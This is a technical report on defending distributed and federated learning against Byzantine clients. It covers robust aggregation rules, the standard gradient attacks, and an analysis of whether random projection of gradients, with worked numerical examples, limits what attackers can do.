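# Random projection of gradients as a defence against Byzantine clients in distributed learning

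## Distributed training and Byzantine clients

Distributed learning trains one machine learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, or client, keeps its own data and calculates how the model should change to fit those data better. A central server combines these changes into one, applies it to the model and sends the new model back to the clients. When the clients are phones, hospitals or companies that do not share their data, this is usually called federated learning.

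The server cannot see the clients' data, so it has no direct way to tell a faulty or malicious message from an honest one. A client that may send anything is called a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing. Most defences change how the server combines the messages, whereas random projection of gradients has each client send only a few numbers computed from its full gradient.

### One round of training

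This report treats a model as a vector θ of d numbers, called its parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model fits some data. The gradient of the loss is also a vector of d numbers, each giving how fast the loss rises as the corresponding parameter increases. Moving the parameters slightly against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training round. The server sends the model parameters θ to all n clients. Client i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data and sends it back. The server then aggregates the n gradients. In the undefended version, it takes their plain average g and replaces θ with θ − γg, where the learning rate γ is a small positive number. Training repeats this round hundreds or thousands of times.

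A plain average gives every client complete control over the result. Suppose a model has one parameter and four clients, and the three honest clients send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which average 1.0. To make the average of all four messages −5, the fourth client needs them to sum to −20. The honest messages sum to 3, so it sends −23. The same subtraction works for any target and in every coordinate of a longer vector. If there are more honest clients, the attacker only has to send a bigger number. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) also notes that one malicious machine is enough to break averaging.

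The attacker in this example needs to know what the other clients sent, and the usual threat model assumes that it does. In Gupta and colleagues' version, up to b of the n clients are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. The Byzantine clients know the learning algorithm, see every message between the server and the honest clients, and may collude. Few real attackers would see this much, but a guarantee against this attacker also holds against all weaker ones.

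The server's goal becomes minimising the average loss over the honest clients rather than all clients, since the b Byzantine clients may have no meaningful loss. Finding that minimum is generally infeasible for neural networks, so theorists look for a point where the gradient of the honest loss is close to zero. They also assume that b is less than n/2, because otherwise the Byzantine clients could pass for the honest majority.

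### Measuring the robustness of a rule

A robust aggregation rule is a replacement for the plain average that limits how far Byzantine messages can move the aggregate. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure of this that later work has taken up. A rule F is (b, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and for every set H containing n − b of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_H‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − b)) · Σ_{i∈H} ‖xᵢ − x̄_H‖²

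Here xᵢ is the message of client i, x̄_H is the mean of the messages in H, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. If H is the set of honest clients, the left side is the rule's squared error, the squared distance between its output and the honest average. The sum on the right, divided by n − b, is the honest spread, the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. The inequality says that the squared error is at most κ times the honest spread, where κ is the robustness constant. It has to hold for every possible H because the server does not know which clients are honest. Messages outside H do not appear on the right, so Byzantine messages cannot change the bound.

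In the example with four clients, suppose the server drops the highest and lowest messages and averages the rest. It discards −23 and 1.2 and gets 0.9. The squared error is 0.01, while the spread of the honest messages is about 0.027. The attacker has moved the aggregate by 0.1, compared with 6 under plain averaging.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can achieve κ = 0. Suppose n − b clients send 0 and b clients send 1. The clients sending 0 might be exactly the honest ones, in which case their spread is zero and the rule must output 0. But the same values could arise if all the clients sending 1 are honest and b of those sending 0 are Byzantine. The honest average is then b/(n − b), so the output of 0 is wrong by that amount. Calculating the spread in this case gives κ ≥ b/(n − 2b), which is 0.44 for 4 Byzantine clients among 17.

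### The standard rules

For each of the d coordinates, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the n values, discards the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole vectors. For each client's vector, it sums the squared distances to the nearest vectors (n − b of them, including the vector itself, in Allouah and colleagues' version), and it outputs the vector with the smallest sum. The aggregate is therefore one client's unaltered gradient, and the other clients' work is wasted. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say this can slow training by a factor of n when nobody is attacking.

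The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. It is the ordinary median in one dimension, but the server has to approximate it numerically in higher dimensions.

Nearest-neighbour mixing is a preparatory step and needs one of the other rules after it. It replaces each vector with the average of that vector's n − b nearest neighbours, itself included, which pulls the honest vectors closer together.

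A small case shows how much these differ. Ten honest clients disagree, five sending −1 and five sending +1, so that the honest average is 0. One Byzantine client joins in with +1. The geometric median and Krum both output 1, since +1 is now the majority value. The trimmed mean removes one value at each end and outputs 1/9. With nearest-neighbour mixing beforehand, Krum outputs 0.2. This is essentially the argument with which Allouah and colleagues show that the κ of Krum and of the geometric median stays above a fixed constant even when Byzantine clients are very rare, while that of the trimmed mean shrinks along with their share. Their exact values are these:

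| Rule | Proven κ | With n = 17, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6b/(n − 2b) · (1 + b/(n − 2b)) | 3.9 |
| Krum | 6 · (1 + b/(n − 2b)) | 8.7 |
| Geometric median | 4 · (1 + b/(n − 2b))² | 8.3 |
| Lower limit for any rule | b/(n − 2b) | 0.44 |

Mixing turns a constant κ into one of at most 8b/(n − b) · (κ + 1). This is an improvement when b is small compared with n. For Krum with 5 Byzantine clients in 100, the bound falls from 6.3 to 3.1, but with 4 in 17 it rises from 8.7 to about 24. Yet when Allouah and colleagues tested Krum with 4 Byzantine clients in 17 on MNIST handwritten digits, mixing raised its accuracy under the most damaging attack from 10% (guessing) to 70%. The constants in these theorems are therefore a poor guide to practice, and it is safer to rely on the theorems only for how the bounds scale.

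### The standard attacks

Sign flipping is the simplest attack that does real harm. The Byzantine clients send the honest average multiplied by −1. In label flipping, they follow the protocol but train on wrong labels, such as a 7 for a picture of a 2. In a random-gradient attack, they send noise instead of a gradient. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the attack of the same name, in which the Byzantine clients shift many parameters at once, each by an amount within the ordinary variation among clients. In Fall of Empires, also called inner product manipulation, they send a rescaled and usually reversed copy of the honest average. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as an aggregate whose inner product with the honest average is negative, so that the server steps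 in a direction that increases the loss.

The attacks A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires both have a strength setting. Allouah and colleagues let the attacker search over a range of strengths in every round and use the one that pushes the aggregate furthest from the honest average, which is a harder test of a defence than a fixed strength.

### Why the number of parameters matters

Suppose honest gradients vary around their mean by about σ in each of d coordinates. Squared deviations add up over coordinates, so the squared distance of a typical honest gradient from the mean is about dσ², and the distance is about σ√d. In a model with a million parameters, these small differences put a typical honest gradient about 1,000σ from the mean.

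An attacker can put all of that distance into one coordinate by sending the honest mean with 1,000σ added to a single parameter. The squared distance from this vector to any honest one is then about 2dσ², the same as between two honest clients, so a rule like Krum that uses only distances has no basis for rejecting it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) identified this leeway of √d in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* and used it to damage models trained with Krum and with a median-type rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their remedy, Bulyan, runs Krum repeatedly to make a shortlist, then trims the shortlist coordinate by coordinate. This keeps every coordinate close to that of some honest gradient, provided that n is at least 4b + 3.

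The attacker can also spread the distance across many coordinates, which makes trimming each coordinate much less effective. Baruch and colleagues describe a case with 50 clients, 24 of them Byzantine, in which the colluders can all shift every parameter by 1.75 standard deviations (σ) and still expect their value to be the median. No single coordinate looks odd, but over a million coordinates the shift has a length of 1,750σ. Honest deviations are about as long, but they point in unrelated directions and largely cancel when the server averages them, whereas the colluders' shifts all point the same way. With 20% of clients corrupt, this attack halved the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model, and it also got past Bulyan.

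A Little Is Enough also takes little computation. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter, and an attacker can estimate both from the data of the clients it already controls. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had argued that weaker defences might be enough in practice, because finding the most harmful vector that still looks legitimate would take something like 10²⁰ operations per step for a model with a billion parameters. That may be right, but this attack does not need to find the most harmful vector.

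### Weak and strong rules

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, sort rules by how their bias depends on d. The bias is the distance between the aggregate and the honest average, and they measure it against the standard deviation of the honest vectors in whichever single direction they vary most. For a weak rule the bound on the bias is that standard deviation times a factor that grows like √d. For a strong rule the factor does not grow with d. (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had earlier used "weak" and "strong" differently, for whether a rule also keeps each coordinate close to an honest one.) The comparison by Lee and colleagues, leaving out constants and logarithms, comes to this:

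| Rule | Class | Bias factor | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median | weak | √d | nd |
| Filtering | strong | constant | bd³ |
| No-regret | strong | constant | (n + d³)d |
| Sum of squares | strong | constant | polynomial in n and d |
| Tukey median | strong | constant | NP-hard in d |
| RandEigen | strong | constant | nd |

Modern networks typically have more than 2³⁰ parameters, about a billion. When the number of parameters, d, is that large, √d is about 33,000, so a weak rule guarantees almost nothing. Most strong rules are unusable because d³ is about 10²⁷. Lee and colleagues' rule, RandEigen, is fast because it uses a randomised calculation. Their theory requires fewer than one in twelve vectors to be corrupt, but in their experiments the rule still worked when one in five were.

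The factor of √d is consistent with the values of κ given earlier, none of which contains d, because it comes from the honest spread that κ multiplies. The spread is a sum over all d directions, so if the variance in each direction is at most v, the spread can be as large as dv. A squared error of κ times the spread then allows a bias of √(κd) · √v. This is a worst case. If honest gradients differ mainly along ten directions, the spread is nearer 10v than dv, and the weak rules have a much better guarantee than the table implies. How closely real gradients fit this pattern is an empirical question. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers (2023)* describes the same growth with d, in the final statistical error, as a common problem of the standard robust methods.

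### What differing data make impossible

The spread among honest clients' gradients described so far could come from sampling noise alone, because each client computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data. If each client sends a running average of its recent gradients (momentum), much of this noise cancels. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, the noise's contribution to the error vanishes as training continues.

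Differences between the clients' data do not cancel. Suppose there are ten clients and one parameter θ, and the server knows that two clients are Byzantine. Eight clients report gradients that would lead to θ = 0, and the other two report gradients that would lead to θ = 10. If those two are Byzantine, the right answer is 0. But they may be honest clients with unusual data, and two of the eight may be Byzantine. Then six honest clients favour 0 and two favour 10, so the right answer is their average, 2.5. The server receives identical messages in both cases, round after round, so the output of any aggregation rule will be at least 1.25 away from one of the right answers.

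Allouah and colleagues prove this in general. Let G² bound the spread of the honest clients' full gradients, which each client computes on all its data. Then no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient of the honest loss below ¼ · (b/n) · G². They also show that gradient descent with a (b, κ)-robust rule reaches a squared gradient of at most 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T after T rounds. The 4κG² term is an error floor that remains however long training runs. The trimmed mean, and the other rules after mixing, have a κ of order b/n as long as the Byzantine share is bounded away from one half, so their error floor is within a constant factor of the best possible.

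The floor may also come with a lower maximum number of tolerable attackers. Gupta and colleagues use a more permissive measure that lets the honest spread grow with the honest gradient, up to G² plus B² times the gradient's squared length. The guarantee for robust gradient descent then has n − (2 + B²)b in the denominator. With B = 1, the guarantee stops holding when a third of the clients are Byzantine, well short of a half.

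In practice the loss can be large. In MNIST experiments with 4 Byzantine clients among 17, and data so uneven that many clients held mostly one digit, accuracy without any attack was 98%. Under the most damaging attack, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell to 27%. With nearest-neighbour mixing, it fell only to 79%, the highest worst-case accuracy of any combination compared. Uneven data also make attackers harder to detect. Liu and colleagues found that honest gradients then tend to form a dense cluster away from their own average. Byzantine clients can hide in that cluster, and honest clients outside it look like attackers.

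Random projection probably won't remove this floor, since unusual clients would still be hard to tell from dishonest ones however short the messages were. The √d problem, however, comes from the number of coordinates in which a client can deviate, and sending less about each coordinate doesn't reduce that number. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote (2025)* analyses a method where clients send only the sign of each coordinate, and it still lists very high dimension among the method's limitations. If each client could send only k numbers, with k far smaller than d, would attackers have correspondingly less room to deviate?

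## How training on random projections works

A client can describe its gradient g in k numbers by measuring it along k random directions. Each direction is a vector of d numbers, and measuring g along it means taking the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Stacking the directions as rows gives a k × d projection matrix S, and the k measurements are Sg, the client's projected values. All clients use the same directions in a given round.

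*CORE* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used this scheme to reduce communication between honest computers. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization* (Neto, Bakshi and colleagues, 2024) combined it with robust aggregation in a method called CyBeR-0. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025) extended CyBeR-0 to clients whose data differ.

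### One round

Before training, the server sends every client a shared seed. This is a short number that starts a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but is always the same for the same seed. A round then has five steps:

1. The server and the clients each generate the same S from the seed and the round number.
2. Client i computes its projected values yᵢ = Sgᵢ and sends them. A Byzantine client sends any k numbers it likes.
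3. The server applies a robust aggregation rule to the n short vectors and gets one vector y of k numbers.
4. The server lifts y back to d dimensions by computing Sᵀy. This is the sum of the k directions, each multiplied by its entry of y. The server then replaces θ with θ − γSᵀy.
5. The server sends y to the clients. They already know S and the old θ, so they can make the same update themselves.

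Egger and colleagues build the seed for each direction from the original seed, the round number, the client's local step number and the direction's index. Anyone can therefore regenerate a single direction without storing the others. A client that has missed some rounds can catch up by replaying the old seeds and aggregated values, as in the attack-free method of *Converge Faster, Talk Less* (2025).

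A model with four parameters illustrates the arithmetic. Let the two directions be u₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and u₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which are orthonormal (perpendicular and each of length 1). Three clients are honest and the fourth is Byzantine.

| Client | Gradient | Projected values |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (5, 2, 0, 1) | 4, 3 |
| Honest 2 | (3, 3, 1, 3) | 5, 1 |
| Honest 3 | (4, 1, −1, 2) | 3, 2 |
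| Byzantine | – | −100, 100 |

The first client's values, for instance, are ½(5 + 2 + 0 + 1) = 4 and ½(5 + 2 − 0 − 1) = 3. The server applies the trimmed mean with b = 1 to each direction. For u₁ it drops −100 and 5 and averages 3 and 4, which gives 3.5. For u₂ it drops 1 and 100, and the remaining values average 2.5. Lifting these averages gives 3.5u₁ + 2.5u₂ = (3, 3, 0.5, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the server subtracts (0.3, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05) from the parameters. It then sends 3.5 and 2.5 to the clients, and every client does the same subtraction.

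The honest clients' projected values average to (4, 2), which lifts to (3, 3, 1, 1), so the attacker has changed the last two entries of the update by 0.5 each. A plain average would have given aggregated values of −22 and 26.5 and a lifted update of (2.25, 2.25, −24.25, −24.25).

Even without an attacker, the update would be (3, 3, 1, 1), while the honest average gradient is (4, 2, 0, 2). The difference, (1, −1, −1, 1), is perpendicular to both directions, so it has no effect on any client's projected values. Its length is 2, compared with about 0.7 for the attacker's shift, so in this round the projection distorts the update more than the attack does.

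### Why the server aggregates the short vectors

The server could also lift each client's message first and then aggregate the n lifted vectors, each with d entries. For a plain average the order makes no difference, but for a trimmed mean it does. Egger and colleagues give an example with three vectors:

v₁ = (2, 2, 0), v₂ = (0, −1, −1), v₃ = (4, 0, −4)

All three vectors lie in the plane spanned by (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), where the middle entry is the sum of the outer two. With b = 1, the trimmed mean keeps only the median of each coordinate, which gives (2, 0, −1). Its outer entries sum to 1, not 0, so it lies outside the plane that contains its inputs.

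The server can no longer describe this update to the clients with two numbers, so it has to either send all d entries or project the result back onto the plane, which takes more computation and adds another error. Aggregating the short messages before lifting avoids this problem. If S has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), then the three vectors are the lifted forms of the short messages (2, 0), (0, −1) and (4, −4). The trimmed mean of the short messages is (2, −1), which lifts to (2, 1, −1), a vector in the plane.

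Krum would not have this problem, because it always outputs one of its inputs. It still takes far less computation on short vectors than on full gradients. With 100 clients, a million parameters and 64 directions, the server compares 6,400 numbers instead of 100 million.

### Two ways to get a projected value

The obvious way is to compute the gradient and take its inner product with each direction. A client can also avoid computing the gradient at all. The inner product of g with a direction v is the slope of the loss along v, and the client can estimate a slope from two values of the loss. If F is the client's loss and μ is a small step, then

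v · g ≈ (F(θ + μv) − F(θ − μv)) / (2μ)

This is a two-point zero-order estimate, called "zero-order" because it uses only function values, not derivatives. For example, let F(θ) = θ₁² + 3θ₂. At θ = (1, 2), the gradient is (2, 3), and its inner product with v = (0.6, 0.8) is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. With μ = 0.1, the two losses are F(θ + μv) = 7.3636 and F(θ − μv) = 6.6436. Their difference, 0.72, divided by 2μ = 0.2 is also 3.6. The estimate is exact here because F is quadratic. For other losses, the error shrinks with μ, which Egger and colleagues set to 0.001.

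The second way saves memory because it computes only the loss. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, works backwards through the network and needs the intermediate results (activations) of every layer. Computing the loss takes only a forward pass, which can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. The client adds μv to the parameters and measures the loss, subtracts 2μv and measures it again, then adds μv to restore the model. It doesn't need to store the direction v, because it regenerates v from the seed one entry at a time for each of these steps.

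Malladi, Gao and colleagues introduced this way of fine-tuning language models, under the name MeZO, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023). In tests reported in *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning needed up to 12 times as much memory as running the model, while MeZO needed little more than running it. *AGZO* (2026) reports a memory saving of roughly a factor of four.

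The memory saved by zero-order methods depends on whether the backpropagation they are compared with also uses memory-saving techniques. One such technique is checkpointing, which stores the activations of only some layers and recomputes the rest. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) estimates that this typically cuts the number of stored layers from L to about √L. *ZOIF* (2026) used gradients of a language model with about a billion parameters to select training data. With checkpointing and with activations moved off the graphics card, backpropagation needed 3.18 GB, against 2.96 GB for the zero-order method, and took nearly three times as long as ordinary backpropagation. That test did not involve training, but it suggests that the largest reported savings overstate the advantage over well-tuned backpropagation.

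The zero-order estimate is slow when k is large. As Neto and colleagues note, it needs 2k evaluations of the loss to produce k projected values, whereas computing the gradient and projecting it takes one gradient and k inner products. With 64 directions, the zero-order estimate takes 128 forward passes on each batch. It therefore suits clients with little memory when k is small. The server follows the same protocol in both cases.

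### What lifting does to a gradient

In the example with four parameters, lifting returned only part of the honest average. Adding the directions ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1) gives a set of four perpendicular directions. If each round uses two of the four at random, each direction is used in half of the rounds, so the lifted vector is on average half of the gradient. Multiplying S by √(d/k), here √2, corrects this because the factor applies once in projecting and once in lifting, which doubles the lifted vector. Lifting is then unbiased, meaning that the average of SᵀSg over all draws of S is exactly g.

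Theoretical analyses usually use a Gaussian S, whose entries are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1/k. S needs no further scaling because the diagonal entries of SᵀS, each a sum of k squares with mean 1/k, have mean 1, and the other entries have mean 0.

Lifting the average of honest values is unbiased, so the errors tend to cancel over many rounds, although a robust rule such as the trimmed mean adds an error of its own. The cancellation requires fresh directions in every round. With fixed directions, every update is a combination of the same k vectors, so the model never leaves the k-dimensional plane in which it started. In the example, training would never correct the missing part (1, −1, −1, 1).

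*Scalar Communication via Random Direction Refreshing for Distributed Optimization* (Rostami and Kia, 2026) describes a similar failure between two computers that train without a server and send each other projections of their models. One has the loss ½‖z − a‖² and the other ½‖z + a‖², so the best shared model is z = 0. If the projection direction is fixed and perpendicular to a, the first computer can stay at a and the second at −a forever, because both send 0 even though their models differ. Some methods have a milder form of this limitation by design. FedKSeed, which *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) builds on, draws all updates from a fixed pool of seeds so that one coefficient per seed records the whole training history.

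Being right on average says nothing about how far off a single round is. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, calculate the second moment, which is the average squared length of the lifted vector. For a Gaussian S it is

E‖SᵀSg‖² = (d + k + 1)/k · ‖g‖²

The formula comes from writing SᵀSg as a sum of k vectors, one for each row of S, expanding the squared length into k² inner products, and adding up their averages. The k(k − 1) products of vectors from different rows average ‖g‖²/k² each, and the k products of a vector with itself average (d + 2)‖g‖²/k² each. If the entries of S are ±1/√k instead, the factor is (d + k − 1)/k, and for scaled orthonormal directions it is d/k.

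With a million parameters and 64 directions the factor is about 15,600, so a lifted gradient is typically 125 times as long as the gradient itself. Almost all of that length is random error. The server has to compensate with a smaller learning rate. Suppose that L bounds the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. After a step with learning rate γ, the average loss is then at most

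F(θ) − γ‖g‖² + ½Lγ² · (d + k + 1)/k · ‖g‖²

The best γ is k/(L(d + k + 1)), and the guaranteed progress per round is k/(d + k + 1) of what the full gradient would guarantee. In this example, that fraction is 1/15,600.

This bound assumes the worst case, in which the loss curves as strongly as L in all d directions. Random error does little harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat. For linear models, Yue and colleagues prove that if k is about as large as the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one, training takes about as many rounds as with full gradients, up to constants and logarithms. A model with a million parameters but only ten strongly curved directions might need a k of about ten. A similar effect probably explains how CyBeR-0 could fine-tune a language model with k = 1.

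### What projected values preserve

Robust rules such as Krum compare clients with one another, and comparing requires much less than reconstructing a gradient. The relevant fact is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss property. Let ε be the distortion that the server can accept and δ the acceptable probability of failure. If k is at least a constant times log(1/δ)/ε², then for any two vectors u and v chosen before the draw of S,

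(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖Su − Sv‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting v = 0 gives the same statement for lengths. Both the Gaussian S and the one with entries ±1/√k have this property.

The required number of random directions, k, does not depend on the number of parameters. *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) shows that when ε and δ are small, the smallest possible k is about 4 ln(1/δ)/ε². Keeping one squared distance within 10%, with a 1% chance of failure, takes about 1,800 directions. With the same overall chance of failure, keeping all 4,950 squared distances among a hundred clients within 10% takes about 5,200 directions for one round and about 8,000 for 1,000 rounds. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proves that this way of preserving all the distances among a set of vectors is optimal up to a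 constant factor.

Random projection preserves lengths much less reliably when k, the number of random directions, is as small as it is in some methods. With 64 Gaussian directions, the projected squared length is within roughly 50% of the true value 99% of the time. With a single direction, it falls below a tenth of the true value about a quarter of the time.

Inner products survive in a different sense. Shestakov and colleagues use the identity ⟨u, v⟩ = ¼(‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖²) to show that

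|⟨Su, Sv⟩ − ⟨u, v⟩| ≤ ε‖u‖‖v‖

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The error is a fraction of the product of the two lengths, not of the inner product itself. If two gradients are nearly perpendicular, their inner product is small, and projection can change its sign. This matters for methods that judge a client by whether its gradient points the same way as a trusted one.

A random projection can preserve the distances between clients' gradients even when k is too small to lift a gradient accurately back to the full parameter space. In a model with a million parameters, k = 5,200 random directions are enough to compare a hundred clients, but a lifted gradient is about 14 times as long as the original. With k this size, the server can aggregate well and still take a very noisy step.

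The guarantee also depends on when S becomes known. Honest gradients satisfy the condition if the server draws S only after θ is fixed, so Shestakov and colleagues have the server send a new seed every round. In CyBeR-0, one initial seed determines all later directions, so Byzantine clients could work them out in advance and use them to steer θ. In both protocols, a Byzantine client chooses its k numbers after seeing S, and those numbers need not come from any gradient.

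### Random coordinates and dense directions

In a simpler scheme, each client sends k randomly chosen entries of its gradient. This is a special case of projection in which each row of S has a single nonzero entry, √(d/k), and it is also unbiased. *Resilient Federated LQR over Noisy and Lossy Uplinks via Scalar Communication* (Rostami, Talebi and Kia, 2026) shows that for k = 1 the average squared error of lifting is (d − 1)‖g‖², the same as for a direction with entries ±1. In both cases, averaging over several independent directions divides this error by the number of directions.

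Choosing k of the d coordinates at random does not reliably preserve distances. Shestakov and colleagues consider a vector whose only nonzero entry is the first. The first coordinate is left out with probability 1 − k/d, or 99.99% for 64 coordinates out of a million, and all the projected values are then 0. When it is included, the squared length comes out 15,625 times too large. The squared length is therefore correct on average but far off in almost every single draw.

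Dense directions, in which all or most entries are nonzero, preserve the length of a gradient concentrated in a few coordinates more reliably than single coordinates do. The gradient (4, 0, 0, 0) has squared length 16. If two of its four coordinates are chosen at random and scaled by √2, the projected squared length is 32 half of the time and 0 the other half. With two of the four dense directions from the earlier example and the same scaling, it is 16 for every possible pair. Those directions have the same problem with other gradients, such as (2, 2, 2, 2), which lies entirely along u₁. Practical versions therefore flip the sign of each gradient entry at random before projecting. In high dimensions, this makes it unlikely that a given gradient lines up with only a few of the directions.

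Real gradients resemble the bad case for random coordinates. Shestakov and colleagues took pairs of gradients of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and compressed them to a tenth of their size. The error in the inner product, as a fraction of the product of the lengths, averaged between 0.05 and 0.09 for various dense projections and 1.85 for random coordinates. Random coordinates changed the angle between the two gradients by only about 3°, no worse than the dense projections did, so their error is mainly in the lengths. On random matrices, which the researchers compressed to half their size, random coordinates did as well as the dense projections.

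Without attackers, neither dense directions nor random coordinates are always better for training. Rostami and Kia simulated 20 computers that trained a model with 64 parameters. When the computers disagreed about a single coordinate, the final error was 0.005 with dense directions and 0.076 with random coordinates. When the disagreement was spread over 36 coordinates, the error was 0.0041 with dense directions and 0.0024 with random coordinates.

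Random coordinates also take little compute, since a client only has to pick out k entries. A dense S has k times d entries, which is about 60 trillion for compressing ResNet-18's gradient to half its size. Even if clients regenerate the matrix from the seed instead of storing it, they still have to do that many multiplications. Structured matrices avoid most of this work. One kind combines random sign flips with a fast transform and takes on the order of d log d operations. Another multiplies each layer's weight matrix by one small random matrix on each side. For ResNet-18 at the same compression, Shestakov and colleagues stored all these small matrices in 70 MB and compressed and restored a gradient in 6.5 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 3.8 milliseconds for random coordinates.

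## What attackers lose and what they keep

The argument for random projection as a defence is that a client that sends only k numbers can change the global update only along the round's k random directions. Egger and colleagues make this argument for CyBeR-0, where aggregating the short messages limits "the attackers' ability to manipulate the global update outside the chosen subspace". The subspace consists of all combinations of the k directions. Cai, Chen and Zhu (2025) make the same argument for k = 1 with FeedSign, a method for fine-tuning large models in which all clients measure their gradients along a single shared direction per round. A client that adds noise or trains on wrong labels then reports a wrong number for that direction, so it can "only change the amplitude of the gradient".

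Both statements are correct for a single round, but neither establishes how far an attacker can push the model update along the remaining directions, or how much the honest clients also lose.

### Direction within one round

Whatever numbers the clients send, the lifted update stays in the round's subspace. (If clients take several local steps per round with new directions for each, as CyBeR-0 allows, there are k directions per step.)

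This restricts an attacker that wants to make one particular change v to the model. The closest it can get is the projection of v onto the subspace, which for a random subspace has on average k/d of v's squared length. Egger and colleagues' MNIST model is a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters (784 pixel weights and an offset for each of ten digits). They use k = 64, so the projection has on average about 0.8% of v's squared length, and even the best available update is at an angle of about 85° to v.

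Most of the standard attacks only try to raise the honest loss, and a direction for doing that is always available. Let g be the honest average gradient. When the server subtracts γSᵀy from the parameters, the honest loss changes by about −γ⟨y, Sg⟩. For a given length of y, the most harmful choice is therefore a negative multiple of Sg, and the attacker knows Sg under the usual threat model. Sign flipping and Fall of Empires work on the k projected values just as they do on the d coordinates of the full gradient. Egger and colleagues accordingly let their simulated attackers manipulate the projected values directly, which they consider the strongest form of attack. The projection does prevent attackers from moving the model in some directions, but honest clients can't move it in those directions either.

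Sending fewer numbers also makes it easier for an attacker to search for the most harmful message that still looks legitimate. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had expected this search to be impractical in large models. With k = 1, the attacker only has to try values of a single number.

### Size

Projection does not limit the size of the values a client sends, so under plain averaging one Byzantine client can still set each aggregated value to any number, even with k = 1. For example, it can move the model backwards along the shared direction 100 times as far as the honest clients would have moved it forwards. A 32-bit number, the format that Cai and colleagues assume for projected values, can be as large as about 3 × 10³⁸. The direction hardly matters for steps of that size, because a large enough random change to all its parameters makes a neural network useless.

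Any limit on the size of the values clients send has to come from the aggregation rule. FeedSign counts only the sign of each value, so a client can't gain influence by sending a larger one. Cai and colleagues compare it with ZO-FedSGD, which averages unbounded values, but the Byzantine client in their ZO-FedSGD tests sent random numbers, a much milder attack than choosing the most damaging number. Shestakov and colleagues found that plain averaging failed with both projected and full gradients when 60% of the clients trained on flipped labels.

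### Signal and spread shrink together

With a robust rule, an attacker can hide only within the spread of the honest clients' gradients. That spread is a sum over directions, so keeping 100 of 10,000 directions makes it about 100 times smaller. The average honest gradient also shrinks, so the smaller spread does not by itself establish the gain expected from the degrees-of-freedom argument.

The effect is easiest to see in a simple model where the k random directions are orthonormal, the honest gradients are fixed before the server draws the directions, and the attacker always achieves the largest error that the rule's guarantee allows. A full set of d such directions would capture the whole squared length of any vector, and each direction captures the same share on average, so k directions capture k/d of it on average. This applies to the honest average and to every honest client's deviation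 from it.

Suppose d = 10,000, k = 100, the squared length of the honest average (the signal) is 1, the honest spread is 4 and the robustness constant κ is 0.1. With full gradients, the squared error is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is 0.4 times the squared signal. After projection, the squared signal is 0.01, the spread is 0.04 and the squared error is 0.004, so the ratio is still 0.4. Scaling S to make lifting unbiased multiplies all these quantities by the same factor, so it does not change the ratio either.

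With 100 random directions, the captured share of a fixed vector's squared length varies between draws, typically by about 14% of its mean. If projection preserves all the relevant squared lengths to within a factor of 1 ± ε, the ratio grows by at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is 1.22 for ε = 0.1. The same factor multiplies κ in Egger and colleagues' convergence theorems. In these guarantees, projection therefore roughly preserves the rule's robustness but does not improve it.

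For strong rules, projection can make matters much worse. The error of a strong rule depends on how much honest vectors vary in the single direction where they vary most, not on the sum over all directions. Suppose that the honest noise is isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction. A spread of 4 over 10,000 directions is a variance of 0.0004 in each. Projection discards most of the directions but leaves the variance in the remaining ones at 0.0004. If the rule's squared error equals this variance, the comparison looks like this:

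| | Full gradients | 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared signal | 1 | 0.01 |
| Honest spread | 4 | 0.04 |
| Squared error with κ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Relative to squared signal | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Squared error of a strong rule | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
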